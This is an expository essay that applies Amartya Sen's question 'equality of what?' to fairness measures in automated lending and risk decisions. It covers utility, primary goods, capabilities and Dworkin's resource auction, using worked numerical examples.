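# Sen's question "equality of what?" and the measurement of fairness in automated decisions

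## What is a currency of equality, and what do automated decisions distribute?

Suppose a computer program makes a bank's lending decisions and approves 50 of every 100 applicants from each of two social groups. The groups have equal approval rates, but they may receive unequal amounts of money, because loans differ in size. They may also benefit unequally from the loans, since one borrower may buy a van and double her earnings while another takes on a debt he cannot repay. And applicants who would have repaid may have had a better chance of approval in one group than in the other. Anyone who claims that the bank treats the groups equally therefore has to say in what respect. The *currency of equality* of a theory or statistic is the kind of benefit or burden it compares between people. Philosophers have argued for more than forty years about which currency matters for justice. People who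 build or audit automated systems pick one whenever they choose a statistic to compare between groups, whether or not they think of it that way.

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, gave the question its usual form in *Equality of What?*, a lecture he delivered at Stanford University in 1979 and published in 1980. He rejected the leading answers of the time and sketched his own. Computer scientists came to the question much later, through conflicting measures of fairness. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that many US states and localities use to predict reoffending, wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, so by that measure the program treated the groups alike. Researchers then proved, as the Stanford Encyclopedia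 of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts, that an imperfect tool cannot be equal in both ways when the groups reoffend at different rates, so anyone choosing a measure needed a reason for the choice. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, looked for reasons in political philosophy and applied Sen's question to the outcomes that algorithms distribute. According to *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), researchers tied group fairness criteria to egalitarianism only after the criteria had been developed.

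### Currency and distributive rule

A theory of fair shares has to settle what people should have shares of and how large the shares should be. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2010), in *Justifying the capabilities approach to justice*, calls these the metric and the rule. G. A. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, called the metric a "currency", and Sen has called it a "space". Pogge (2002), in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, treats all three words as synonyms. "Currency" is the safest of them for discussing automated decisions, because in machine learning a "fairness metric" is a statistic, such as an approval rate, that analysts compare between social groups.

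The *distributive rule* might be that everyone gets the same, that the total is as large as possible, that the worst-off person has as much as possible, or that everyone has enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) illustrates how the choice of rule matters by comparing two societies. In the first, Anna has 1 unit of utility and Bob has 100. In the second, they have 20 each. Someone who wants the largest total prefers the first society, which has 101 units rather than 40. Someone who wants equal shares prefers the second, and so does someone who cares most about the worst off, since Anna has 20 units there instead of 1. All three count utility and disagree only about how it should be distributed.

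The next example keeps the rule fixed and changes the currency. Two tenants have 30 sacks of fuel between them for the winter. A sack keeps one tenant's well-insulated flat warm for two days, but heats the other's draughty flat for only one.

| Division of the fuel | Warm days, insulated flat | Warm days, draughty flat |
|---|---|---|
| 15 sacks each | 30 | 15 |
| 10 sacks to the insulated flat, 20 to the draughty one | 20 | 20 |

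A landlord who believes in equal shares of fuel must choose 15 sacks each and reject the other division, while one who believes in equal shares of warmth must do the opposite. They reach opposite verdicts even though they agree on every fact and on the rule that shares should be equal.

An argument for a currency therefore doesn't settle which rule should govern its distribution. At the end of his lecture, Sen says that his own proposed index "can be used in many different ways". It could be used to demand equality, to give priority to the worst off, or to add up gains much as a utilitarian would. The later literature supports him. Robeyns (2015), in *On G. A. Cohen's "On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice"*, finds the currencies that Cohen and Sen favour to be much more alike than different. Yet Cohen wants equality in his, while most theorists who follow Sen want everyone to reach a sufficient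 level.

How much equality should count against other values is a separate question from what should be equalised. Cohen gives the example of someone who objects that a society that always put the relief of misery first could never maintain its cathedrals. That person has a reason to stop short of full equality of welfare, but may still think that welfare is the right thing to equalise, so far as anything is.

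### Resources, welfare and capability

*Resources* are things a person can possess or use, such as income, goods and legal rights. The American philosopher John Rawls gave the most discussed list in *A Theory of Justice* (1971): rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. He called these *primary goods* and presumed that every rational person wants them, whatever else that person wants.

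*Welfare* is how well a life goes for the person who lives it; economists usually call the quantity utility. Cohen distinguishes two readings, enjoyment and the satisfaction of preferences. A preference can be satisfied without producing any enjoyment. If a woman wants her estranged brother to recover from an illness and he does, her preference is satisfied even if she never hears of it.

A *functioning* is something a person actually does or is, such as moving about or being well nourished, and a *capability* is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. A tenant who has plenty of fuel but likes a cold bedroom has the capability to live in a warm flat but not the functioning. A *conversion factor* is anything that affects what someone can do with a resource. It can lie in the person's body, in social customs or in the surroundings, like the draught in the second flat.

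An example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* illustrates all of these. A person without legs owns a standard bicycle and finds it delightful. The bicycle is the same resource for this person as for any other owner, and it may add a good deal to their welfare, but it does not add to their capability to get about.

### From an applicant's features to a decision

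Many algorithms, such as those that translate text or unlock a phone, don't allocate anything. Most of those that allocate benefits or burdens follow a common sequence. *Classification* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) describes this sequence in general form, and the bank's program can illustrate it.

The program starts with features of the *decision subject*, the person it is deciding about. These features are income, existing debts, and a record of past payments. The bank has the same features for earlier borrowers and also knows which of them repaid. A learning algorithm uses these records to estimate how likely repayment is for each combination of features. A predicted probability of 0.8 means that about 80 of every 100 people with those features repay, but the bank cannot tell from it whether this applicant is one of the 80.

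The bank then needs a threshold, the probability of repayment above which it lends. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad for the bank, it would set the threshold at one half, which gives the fewest mistakes. Usually one kind is worse. Suppose the bank earns $1,000 when a customer repays a loan and loses $1,500 when the customer doesn't. At a probability of 0.6, the expected gain (0.6 × 1,000 = 600) equals the expected loss (0.4 × 1,500 = 600), so a profit-maximising bank lends above 0.6 and refuses below it. This calculation includes only the bank's gains and losses, not what approval or refusal is worth to the applicant.

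The bank makes its decision by comparing the probability with the threshold, and nobody receives anything until this step. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, urge researchers to keep prediction and decision separate. The separation helps in this example because the bank could use the same probabilities but set a different threshold for one group, or lend smaller sums to more people.

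Automated decisions distribute different things depending on how they are used. Binns classes loans and insurance premiums as mainly affecting resources, and thinks that automatically banning users from an online discussion may affect welfare or capabilities more directly. The division is rough, since a loan for a wheelchair-accessible van affects its owner's resources, capabilities and welfare. Binns also notes that most work on fair machine learning assumes that people in different groups value an outcome in the same way. That assumption may be safe for loan refusals, but it is less safe for systems that recommend films or news, because people don't agree on how to rank the results.

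The true outcome, whether the person repays or defaults, comes last. The standard formal treatment assumes that the program's prediction does not affect this outcome, but Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that this assumption is often false. For example, a school that learns a pupil is likely to drop out may step in and keep the pupil enrolled. In lending, a bank also never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate those outcomes.

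### Four cells and four rates

Suppose an observer knows what every applicant would have done. The decisions and outcomes for 100 applicants from Group A then form a table with four cells, which machine-learning researchers call a confusion table or confusion matrix.

| Group A | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| Refused | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

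If "positive" means approval, the 42 are true positives and the 8 are false positives. The 18 whom the bank refused even though they would have repaid are false negatives, and the remaining 32 are true negatives.

In Group B, fewer applicants would repay, 40 out of 100. The bank again approves 50, which usually requires a lower threshold for this group. Of those 50, 32 would repay and 18 would default. Of the 50 it refuses, 8 would have repaid and 42 would have defaulted. Four rates summarise the results.

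| Rate | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | approved, out of all applicants | 50/100 = 50% | 50/100 = 50% |
| True positive rate | approved, out of those who would repay | 42/60 = 70% | 32/40 = 80% |
| False positive rate | approved, out of those who would default | 8/40 = 20% | 18/60 = 30% |
| Positive predictive value | would repay, out of those approved | 42/50 = 84% | 32/50 = 64% |

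The true positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse. They have the same numerator, 42 in Group A, but different denominators. Technical papers write the decision as Ŷ and the true outcome as Y, with 1 for approval or repayment and 0 for refusal or default. The true positive rate is then P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), the probability of approval among those who would repay. Swapping the two events gives the positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), the probability of repayment among those approved.

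A *group fairness metric* compares one such rate between groups. In the example, the bank's approval rates are exactly equal. Its true positive rate is higher for Group B, where a creditworthy applicant has an 80 percent chance of a loan, than for Group A, where the chance is 70 percent. The positive predictive values differ by 20 points. Which of these gaps matters morally depends on assumptions beyond the arithmetic. All four rates are calculated from numbers of people, so a loan of 500 dollars counts the same as a loan of 50,000.

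A decision-maker can also approve two groups at equal rates while taking much less care with one of them. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a company that hires the same proportion of applicants from two groups, choosing diligently in one and carelessly in the other. It hires more unqualified people from the second group. Those hires then perform worse, so the company's carelessness gives their group a bad track record. This can happen without malice, because a firm that has mostly hired from one group may know more about how to judge that group's members.

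The word "positive" can mean different things in different studies, and it need not refer to anything good. In the risk assessments that Berk et al. discuss, failure is the positive because it motivates the assessment. If the bank had trained its program to predict default, a refusal would be the positive. Its decisions about Group A would be the same, but the false positives would now be the 18 of 60 creditworthy people whom the bank turned away, a false positive rate of 30 percent. Likewise, in ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS, the false positives were defendants whom the program marked as likely to reoffend but who did not.

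## Why did Sen reject both utility and primary goods?

Sen examined three answers to his question: the equality implied by utilitarianism, equality of total utility, and Rawls's equality of primary goods. He argued that each is inadequate and that combining them would not fix this. Much of his argument concerns a disabled person who gets less out of the same income than other people do.

Sen criticised principles in two ways. In a *case-implication critique*, he applied a principle to a particular case and judged whether the result was acceptable. In a *prior-principle critique*, he judged whether the principle fitted a more general one. Examples of such general principles are the philosopher Richard Hare's demand that moral rules give equal weight to everyone's equal interests, and Rawls's test of what people would agree to in an "original position", where they choose rules for their society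 without knowing who they will be in it. Sen found it unclear what people would choose in the original position, and he doubted that prudent choice under imagined ignorance is a good basis for moral judgement in real life. His argument therefore relies more on cases than Rawls's did.

### Equal marginal utility

A utilitarian wants to maximise the sum of everyone's utility. Sen illustrated the kind of equality this involves with the example of dividing a cake. Each person gets utility only from their own share, and each further slice adds less than the one before. If an extra crumb would add more to one person's utility than to another's, moving a crumb from the second person to the first raises the total. The total is largest when an extra crumb would add the same amount to everyone's utility. Economists call this amount *marginal utility*, so a utilitarian equalises marginal utility. Hare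 and the economist John Harsanyi thought that treating people's interests equally leads to exactly this kind of equality.

If everyone got the same utility from the same share, equalizing marginal utilities would also equalize total utilities. Sen called this result "egalitarianism by serendipity" because it depends on an assumption that is usually false. In his counterexample, a disabled person, A, gets half as much utility from any given income as B, a "pleasure-wizard".

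In an illustration that is not Sen's, A and B have 100 units of income between them. A's utility from an income of x is √x, and B's is 2√x. When each has 50, one more unit would add about 0.07 to A's utility and 0.14 to B's, so a utilitarian moves income from A to B. The transfers stop when A's marginal utility, 1/(2√x), equals B's, 1/√x, with each evaluated at that person's own income. This happens when B has four times as much income as A, or 80 units to A's 20.

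| Aim | Income of A | Income of B | Utility of A | Utility of B | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of utility | 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 17.9 | 22.4 |
| Equal goods | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| Equal total utility | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.9 |

With equal incomes, A has half of B's utility. If a utilitarian divides the income to maximize total utility, A ends up with a quarter of B's income and a quarter of B's utility. Sen described such a person as doubly worse off, because they get less utility from the same income and also receive less income.

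Other writers had already discussed the example, so Sen spelled out what it assumes. It concerns people who are at a disadvantage in both total and marginal utility, meaning that they are worse off and would also gain less from extra income. Sen did not suppose that disabled people in general gain little from extra income. Someone with low total utility may gain a great deal from it, in which case a utilitarian will give that person more. The example also doesn't assume that the worse-off person's claim must always win. Utilitarians have left something out if being worse off gives a person any claim beyond the one based on how much they would gain.

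This was a retreat from a stronger principle Sen had defended in the early 1970s, the "weak equity axiom". Gilardone (2011), in *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*, traces the axiom to Sen's reading of Rawls. Under the axiom, if one person would be worse off than another whenever the two had the same income, that person must not be given the smaller income. In the lecture, Sen conceded that rejecting utilitarianism does not require a principle this strong.

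### Utility as a fact and utility as a moral weight

A utilitarian might try to escape the example by changing what the numbers mean. Someone who thinks that income matters more in A's hands could assign A a higher marginal utility, so that maximising the sum would favour A. Sen replied that few people will resist this route to utilitarianism, but only "because it says so little". The utilitarian first decides how much each person's gains matter morally and then chooses utility numbers to match, so the numbers cannot justify the decision. Traditional utilitarians used "utility" to mean a fact about people, such as how happy they are, which someone could in principle establish before deciding how much it matters. The pleasure-wizard example uses the word in this descriptive sense.

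Harsanyi measured utility through choices between risks, using a method developed by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a moderate outcome for certain is exactly as good for someone as a coin toss between the best and worst outcomes, its utility is halfway between theirs. Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions on how people and societies rank risky prospects, the overall good is a sum of utilities measured this way. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that he had not shown that these utilities measure well-being, and so had not defended what utilitarians originally believed.

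In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves sides with Harsanyi. Greaves argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" and "happiness" did not pick out one definite numerical scale. People could say that one life was better than another for the person living it, but there was no settled answer to how many times larger one improvement was than another. On this view, Harsanyi's numbers had no independent quantity to match, and his critics were disputing the meaning of a word.

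If Greaves is right, the statement that A gets "half the utility" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale. But Greaves's argument concerns the scale for a single person's well-being and doesn't address comparisons between people. If someone fixes the scales by attitudes to risk, or on any other ground that doesn't assume the moral answer, A could still gain less than B from another unit of income, as the example requires.

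### Equal total utility and leximin

Someone who wants total utilities to be equal gives A 80 units and B 20, which at least recognises A's disadvantage. But the ideal of equal totals doesn't rank two unequal distributions. Economists often complete the ranking with a rule called *leximin*, which favours the distribution whose worst-off person has more utility. If the worst-off tie, the rule compares the second worst-off, and so on upwards. Many writers attributed this rule to Rawls, although he applied his own principle to primary goods. According to Gilardone, Sen had made the same attribution and began to correct it only in 1979.

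To show how a concern for equality leads to leximin, Sen took four levels of utility, a, b, c and d, from highest to lowest. The pair (a, d) is in an obvious sense more unequal than the pair (b, c), whatever the size of the gaps, so someone who cares only about equality will never rank (a, d) above (b, c). Three further conditions turn this preference into leximin. The first, due to the philosopher Patrick Suppes, is that a distribution is better if it has at least as much utility at every position and more at some position. The second, which economists call unrestricted domain, is that the rule must rank all states of affairs whatever utilities people have. The third, called independence, is that the ranking of two states must depend only on the utilities in those two states.

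This derivation does not use the sizes of the gaps, and Sen thought this made leximin easy to criticise. Leximin ranks (3, 2) above both (10, 1) and (4, 1). Moving to (3, 2) gives the worse-off person one more unit in both cases, but the better-off person loses seven units in the first and one in the second. Anyone who follows leximin must treat the two cases alike, because the rule does not take into account how much people gain or lose. Utilitarians do take this into account, but they disregard how badly off a person already is.

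Leximin also ignores how many people lose. A slight gain to the worst-off person outweighs losses to a million or a billion others. A less extreme rule might give the worse-off person priority over one other person but not over a crowd. Sen's version of this rule, leximin-2, applies leximin when a choice affects only two people and leaves all other cases open. However, Sen (1977) had already proved in *On Weights and Measures* that leximin-2 entails leximin, given unrestricted domain and independence.

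A chain of comparisons gives an idea of why. Suppose that three people have utilities of 1, 10 and 10.

| Step | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Only persons 1 and 2 are affected | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Only persons 1 and 3 are affected | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Each step affects two people and raises the utility of the worse-off one, so someone who accepts leximin-2 must call each step an improvement. They must therefore also call the whole move from (1, 10, 10) to (3, 4, 4) an improvement, even though two people lose six units each so that one can gain two. The same argument works with a million better-off people if we divide the worst-off person's gain into a million parts. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, extended the result to other ideas of equity. Under the same two conditions, a society that decides every two-person conflict equitably,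 in one of several standard senses, must decide all conflicts equitably in that sense.

One possible remedy is to combine utilitarianism with leximin, which could take account of both disadvantage and the size of gains. Sen's own work had taken this direction a few years earlier, but later economists found such mixtures hard to construct. In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) asked whether a tiny gain to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off person. Many people would say no. But anyone who says no and also accepts replication invariance has to give the worst-off full priority, even when a tiny gain to them imposes a substantial sacrifice on any number of well-off people. Replication invariance requires that copying the whole population, so that each person becomes two or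 three people with the same benefits, doesn't change which of two distributions is better.

One way out is to give up that condition. In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne describe a rule that gives the best-off person's benefits a weight of 1, the next person's 2, the next 4, and so on down to the worst-off. Under this rule (3, 10) scores 16 and beats (5, 5), which scores 15. Adding one copy of each person reverses the order, because (5, 5, 5, 5) scores 75 and (3, 3, 10, 10) scores only 66. Fleurbaey and his coauthors find it hard to believe that copying everyone could make such a difference.

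In *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, Sakamoto (2025) proved that no consistent rule can count a gain for everyone as an improvement, give the worst-off even minimal protection, and always let large gains to some fixed number of people, say a thousand, outweigh one person's small loss. A compromise is possible if the gains must instead go to some fixed proportion of the population, though it conflicts with replication invariance once other standard conditions are added. Leximin is therefore not the only alternative to utilitarianism for someone who looks only at utilities.

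### What utilities leave out

Sen had a different objection to mixtures, which would apply even to one that worked perfectly. Utilitarianism, leximin and every combination of them are forms of *welfarism*, the view that we should judge a state of affairs only by people's utilities in it. Welfarists can disagree about how to use the utilities, but they agree that other information matters only as evidence about utilities or as a cause of them. Finding one other kind of information that matters in its own right would be enough to refute welfarism.

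Rawls had pointed out that some people enjoy discriminating against others, and that a utilitarian must count this enjoyment according to its intensity, like any other. He considered such pleasures wrong in themselves. Sen noticed that the argument against utilitarianism works even if the bigot's pleasure merely has no value, or has some value but less than an equally intense pleasure in food or work. In each case one has to know where the pleasure came from, and a utility figure doesn't contain that information. Sen credited the idea to John Stuart Mill, who had denied that there is "parity" between such different feelings.

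How well a person's life is going can depend on whether they are hungry, cold or oppressed, as well as on how they feel about it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon had gone further, arguing that the standards of well-being people use in moral judgements are independent of the tastes and interests of the person being judged. Sen thought this went too far, because a view can count pleasure and satisfied desires alongside objective facts without being welfarist.

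Other claims of equality don't rest on well-being. A woman who earns less than the men beside her can demand the same wage, as Sen put it, "simply because she is doing the same work as the men there". The principle of "equal pay for equal work" would support her even if she were happier than they are or had a large inheritance. A worker's complaint of exploitation may rest on the idea that people deserve what they produce. Sen found it hard to believe that the social movements behind such demands had valued them only as a means to well-being.

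Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, holds that objections to welfarism mostly come from confusing things that are good for their effects with things that are good in themselves. A welfarist can support equal pay, for example, because of the hardship and resentment that unequal pay causes in the long run. Ng argues that nothing would matter morally in a world where no being could be happy or miserable. He infers that in a world where some beings can, what ultimately matters is how things affect their happiness. This inference is questionable, because someone can agree that nothing would matter in a world without feeling and still believe that, once there are beings who feel, it also matters whether they treat one another fairly.

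Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002), in *In Defense of Welfarism*, start from the principle that one state of affairs can be better than another only if it is better for at least one person. Without this principle, they warn, a society may adopt "empty gestures" that benefit nobody and perhaps harm everyone. The principle implies that two states are equally good whenever each person is equally well off in both. They then add versions of unrestricted domain and independence that allow for facts other than welfare, and prove that a rule meeting all these conditions cannot use those facts.

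The proof is valid, but someone who accepts the equal-pay argument will reject the proof's starting point. Two workplaces might give everyone the same well-being while only one pays women fairly, and Sen claims that this difference can matter. On other points the two sides disagree less than it seems, because they use "utility" differently. Sen attacked utility in the sense of pleasure or the fulfilment of desires. Blackorby and colleagues use the word for an index of well-being that should cover every aspect of a good life, and they say that their axioms would lose much of their appeal without such an account. A welfarist who counts hunger as a loss of well-being, even when the hungry person is cheerful, has accepted much of Sen's criticism.

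### Primary goods and "fetishism"

Rawls avoided these problems by comparing people's primary goods instead of their utilities. His first principle of justice gives everyone the most extensive basic liberties compatible with the same liberties for others. His second covers other advantages and includes the *difference principle*, which gives priority to the interests of those who rank lowest on an index of primary goods.

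Sen saw advantages in Rawls's index of primary goods. It can take account of objective conditions, and it can treat pleasures from different sources differently by distinguishing between the goods that produce them. It also avoids an awkward result of applying leximin to utilities, which would require giving more income to people who need champagne and caviar to reach the utility that others get from a sandwich and a beer. Rawls refused to do this because he held people responsible for their own ends.

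A gets nothing extra from the difference principle either. If A and B divide 100 units of income, each receives 50, regardless of A's disability. Rawls had defended setting such cases aside by arguing that they can "distract our moral perception" by arousing pity and anxiety about people distant from us. Sen answered that hard cases do exist, and that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. Gilardone reports that when Sen reprinted the lecture in 1982, he softened this criticism with a footnote saying that Rawls had meant to postpone these cases, not dismiss them. Sen still maintained that a theory of justice could not postpone them.

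The objection also applies well beyond disability. People need different amounts of food, clothing, medicine and fuel depending on their health, their body size, the climate, where they live and what work they do. Sen wrote that if people were very alike, an index of primary goods might be quite a good measure of advantage. He had similarly conceded that utilitarian policy would produce equal utilities if everyone had the same utility function. He thought that human diversity, which is ordinary and widespread, undermines both measures.

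Sen accused Rawls of a kind of "fetishism" for treating goods as if they were themselves advantage, when advantage is a relationship between goods and the person who has them. Utilitarians don't make this mistake, because they value income for the happiness it creates or the desires it satisfies. Sen also thought Rawls went too far in disregarding happiness, which may bear directly on a person's interests even if it isn't the only thing that matters. He found it unclear why people in the original position should be indifferent to the joys and sufferings of the lives they might lead.

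### The contented disabled person

Combining these measures might make up for what each one lacks. Someone could weigh A's goods, A's total utility and how much A would gain from another unit. Sen argued that even this would be inadequate. In his revised example, A has as much total utility as anyone else, perhaps because of a jolly disposition, modest hopes or a belief in a reward in the next life. A's disability and low marginal utility are unchanged.

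Extending the numerical illustration shows this. A now has the same utility function as B, 2√x, but needs a wheelchair costing 30 units to move about as freely as B does. The wheelchair and its price are not from Sen's lecture.

| Division of income | Utility of A | Utility of B | A's income after buying the wheelchair | B's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to A, 50 to B | 14.1 | 14.1 | 20 | 50 |
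| 65 to A, 35 to B | 16.1 | 11.8 | 35 | 35 |

A split of 50 each is now best by all three currencies. It maximises the sum of utilities and makes both total utilities and incomes equal. Moving to 65 and 35 would lower the sum slightly, from 28.3 to 28.0, and make both utilities and incomes unequal. The only argument for the move is that it gives A the same mobility as B and leaves them equal amounts for everything else. With 50 units, A could still buy the wheelchair, but would then have only 20 left for food, rent and clothes, while B had 50.

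This version favors utilitarians more than the lecture's does, because it removes A's marginal disadvantage. A function closer to the lecture's case is √x + 7.1, where the 7.1 comes from A's cheerful temperament and doesn't depend on income. With incomes of 50 units each, A and B again have 14.1 units of utility each, so someone who wants equal total utility leaves their incomes unchanged. But extra income still adds only half as much to A's utility as to B's, so a utilitarian goes back to giving A 20 units and B 80, and A can no longer afford the wheelchair.

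Sen concluded that if people still think A has a claim to help, the claim must rest on something other than goods or utilities. A utilitarian who cares only about happiness can deny that A has a claim, since money spent on a contented person would do more good elsewhere. A welfarist with a broader view of well-being can say that A's life is going less well than A's cheerfulness suggests, and support the wheelchair as a way to improve it. The example is therefore strongest against people who measure advantage by happiness or satisfied desires but still believe society should help A.

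### Equality of basic capabilities

Sen thought the missing element was a person's ability to do certain basic things, which he called "basic capabilities". One is the ability to move about, which A lacks. Sen also mentioned the ability to meet one's nutritional needs, to have clothes and shelter, and to take part in the social life of the community. *Basic capability equality* means equality in these abilities. Sen presented it as a natural extension of Rawls's concern with primary goods that shifts attention "from goods to what goods do to human beings". Utilitarians also look at what goods do for people, but they measure it by a person's mental reaction, so A's good humour can hide the disadvantage from them.

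Sen considered the weighting of different capabilities a serious difficulty. If one policy would improve A's mobility and another would improve A's diet, someone has to decide how much mobility is worth how much nutrition before saying which policy leaves A better off overall. Broad agreement in people's preferences can settle some of these comparisons. For the rest, Sen thought we would have to rely on established conventions about what is important. Rawls faces the same kind of problem when he combines income, opportunities and the other primary goods into a single index.

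Such conventions vary between societies, so any application of basic capability equality will depend on culture. Sen accepted this and observed that the same is true of Rawls's approach. He claimed only that his proposal avoids the fetishism, not that it would give every society the same list of capabilities or the same weights.

Sen also described capability equality as a partial guide, even to the part of morality that concerns equality. It deals with needs, so it doesn't replace claims about desert, such as demands for equal pay or complaints of exploitation. He didn't think the other kinds of equality were irrelevant, either. Gilardone observes that commentators often missed these qualifications, and quotes an interview published in 2011 in which Sen denied being a "capability theorist" and said that a theory of justice could not rest on capability alone.

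The lecture's main thesis is that utilities and primary goods are insufficient even in combination, and Sen ended by stressing that this doesn't depend on his own proposal, basic capability equality. A critic who decides that nobody can weight the capabilities in a defensible way, or that the list is arbitrary, would have a reason to reject that proposal, but would still have to explain why A should have the wheelchair or argue that A has no claim to it.

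## Can equal resources be fair to people with unequal needs?

When A needs a wheelchair and B doesn't, equal incomes leave A with less to spend on everything else. Philosophers who judge fairness by resources disagree about how to handle this case. Rawls set it aside for later and suggested that Sen's idea might help with it then. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin counted health and physical ability as resources and proposed compensating people who have less of them. Pogge kept to Rawls's narrower list, but argued that a careful version of it can deal with most of the inequalities that worried Sen, and that going further has drawbacks.

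### Rawls's reply

Rawls answered Sen in "Social Unity and Primary Goods", an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), edited by Sen and Williams. *A Theory of Justice* had left unclear whether primary goods are simply what people generally want. Rawls now said that the list rests on an ideal of citizens and that no survey of people's wants could settle it. In this ideal, citizens can act from a sense of justice and can form, revise and pursue their own view of what makes life worthwhile. They need freedom of thought to develop these abilities, for example, and income to pursue whatever aims they settle on.

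Rawls also limited the use of primary goods to judging a society's main institutions. In other settings, a doctor should look at what a patient medically needs, a teacher may consider how hard a pupil has tried, and a friend choosing a present thinks about what will please. Rawls could therefore agree that A's doctor should consider A's legs, and still deny that a theory of justice should measure everyone's advantages the way a doctor would.

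Citizens have conflicting views of the good life, so Rawls didn't expect them to agree on how to compare their happiness or success. But he thought they could agree on who has which legal rights and, given a measure of income and wealth, on who has more. This agreement allows a division of responsibility in which society guarantees everyone a fair share of primary goods and citizens adjust their aims to the share they can expect. Rawls therefore gave nothing extra to people with expensive tastes.

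A person can learn to live without fine wine more easily than without a wheelchair. Rawls treated disability separately, assuming that all citizens have physical and mental capacities "within a certain normal range". He did this because he thought the first problem of justice concerns people who cooperate with one another throughout their lives. A legislature could decide how much to spend on their ordinary medical needs once it knew how common different illnesses and accidents were. If this approach worked, it might extend to harder cases. If it didn't work, he wrote, "the idea of primary goods may have to be abandoned". In a footnote he added that special medical needs would probably require a broader notion, and that Sen's basic capabilities might be "an essential complement" to primary goods.

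Lowry (2018), in *Sen's Capability Critique*, thinks the postponement comes in the wrong order, because a theory has to let us acknowledge an inequality before we can ask whether it is unfair. A and B are equal on Rawls's index, so a legislature that bought A a wheelchair could not cite a shortfall on the index as its reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen also worried that a society whose principles suit only people who can contribute equally may go on excluding everyone else. Similarly, a town that builds all its stations with stairs before considering wheelchair users will find lifts much harder to add.

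In later work Rawls objected that measuring capabilities requires taking a stand on which ways of life are valuable. Pogge defends resources, but in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* he calls this a bad argument, because moving about and being well nourished are useful in almost any life, just as income is. He also thinks that Rawls's own method supports Sen's position. The people in the original position want those they represent to succeed in their aims, whatever these are, and they know that poor health can prevent this as surely as a low income can. They would therefore choose a rule that gives more resources to people in poor health. Pogge avoids this conclusion only by rejecting the original position as a test of justice, because he thinks it considers what people end up with and ignores whether their institutions caused a harm or merely failed to prevent it.

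### Dworkin's auction

Dworkin's "Equality of Resources" (1981) describes survivors of a shipwreck on an uninhabited island. None of them has a prior claim to anything there, so they hold an auction. Each gets the same number of clamshells, which are useful only as money. The auctioneer offers every item for sale, splits an item into smaller lots if anyone asks, and adjusts the prices until each lot has exactly one buyer. If someone is still dissatisfied, the auction starts again.

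When the auction ends, nobody prefers another person's bundle of goods to their own. Dworkin called this condition the *envy test*, though it concerns preferences rather than resentment. A simple auction meets the test because anyone who preferred a neighbour's bundle could have bought it with their own shells.

More than one division can pass the envy test, as the lecture notes for Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2019) illustrate with eggs and wine. In Dworkin's version, someone trades everything on the island for plovers' eggs and old claret and gives everyone an identical share. Nobody envies another's share, but a survivor who hates both eggs and claret has good reason to complain. In the auction, this survivor's bids would have affected what was for sale and at what price. The price of a lot also reflects how much other people want it, so someone who buys the only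 beach pays for what the others give up. Dworkin considered this the right way to measure the size of each person's share.

New inequalities arise after the auction, and Dworkin accepted some of them. If one survivor works long hours growing a popular crop while another prefers to lie in the sun, the first will become richer. The second could have done the same, and doesn't want the other's whole life of hard work and higher income. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), a book review, sums up Dworkin's aim as making shares "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive", which means that how much people have may depend on their choices but should not depend on their natural advantages.

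A survivor who can't walk has as many clamshells as the others but fewer resources in Dworkin's sense, which includes health and physical ability. Dworkin considered whether the islanders could also auction people's labour. To control their own time, a gifted farmer would then have to outbid everyone who wanted the farmer's crops, and could not afford to spend that time writing poetry instead of farming. Dworkin called this the slavery of the talented. He therefore left people in charge of their own bodies and looked for a way to compensate those with fewer physical powers. He did not aim to make physical powers equal, because no amount of money could give a blind person the powers of a sighted one, and there would be no limit to what the others owed.

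### Insurance against disability

Dworkin looked to insurance for an answer. If two people face the same risk of an accident and can insure against it on the same terms, but only one does, he thought the difference in how they fare afterwards reflects their choices. But someone born blind never has this choice. According to the notes for Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017), cover for an existing condition would cost more than the care itself.

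Dworkin proposed basing compensation for disability on the insurance people would buy if they had equal money and knew how common each disability was, but not whether they had it. They would still know their ambitions, so they could judge how much a disability would interfere with them. The state would then tax everyone the average premium and pay the average amount of cover to people who have the disability.

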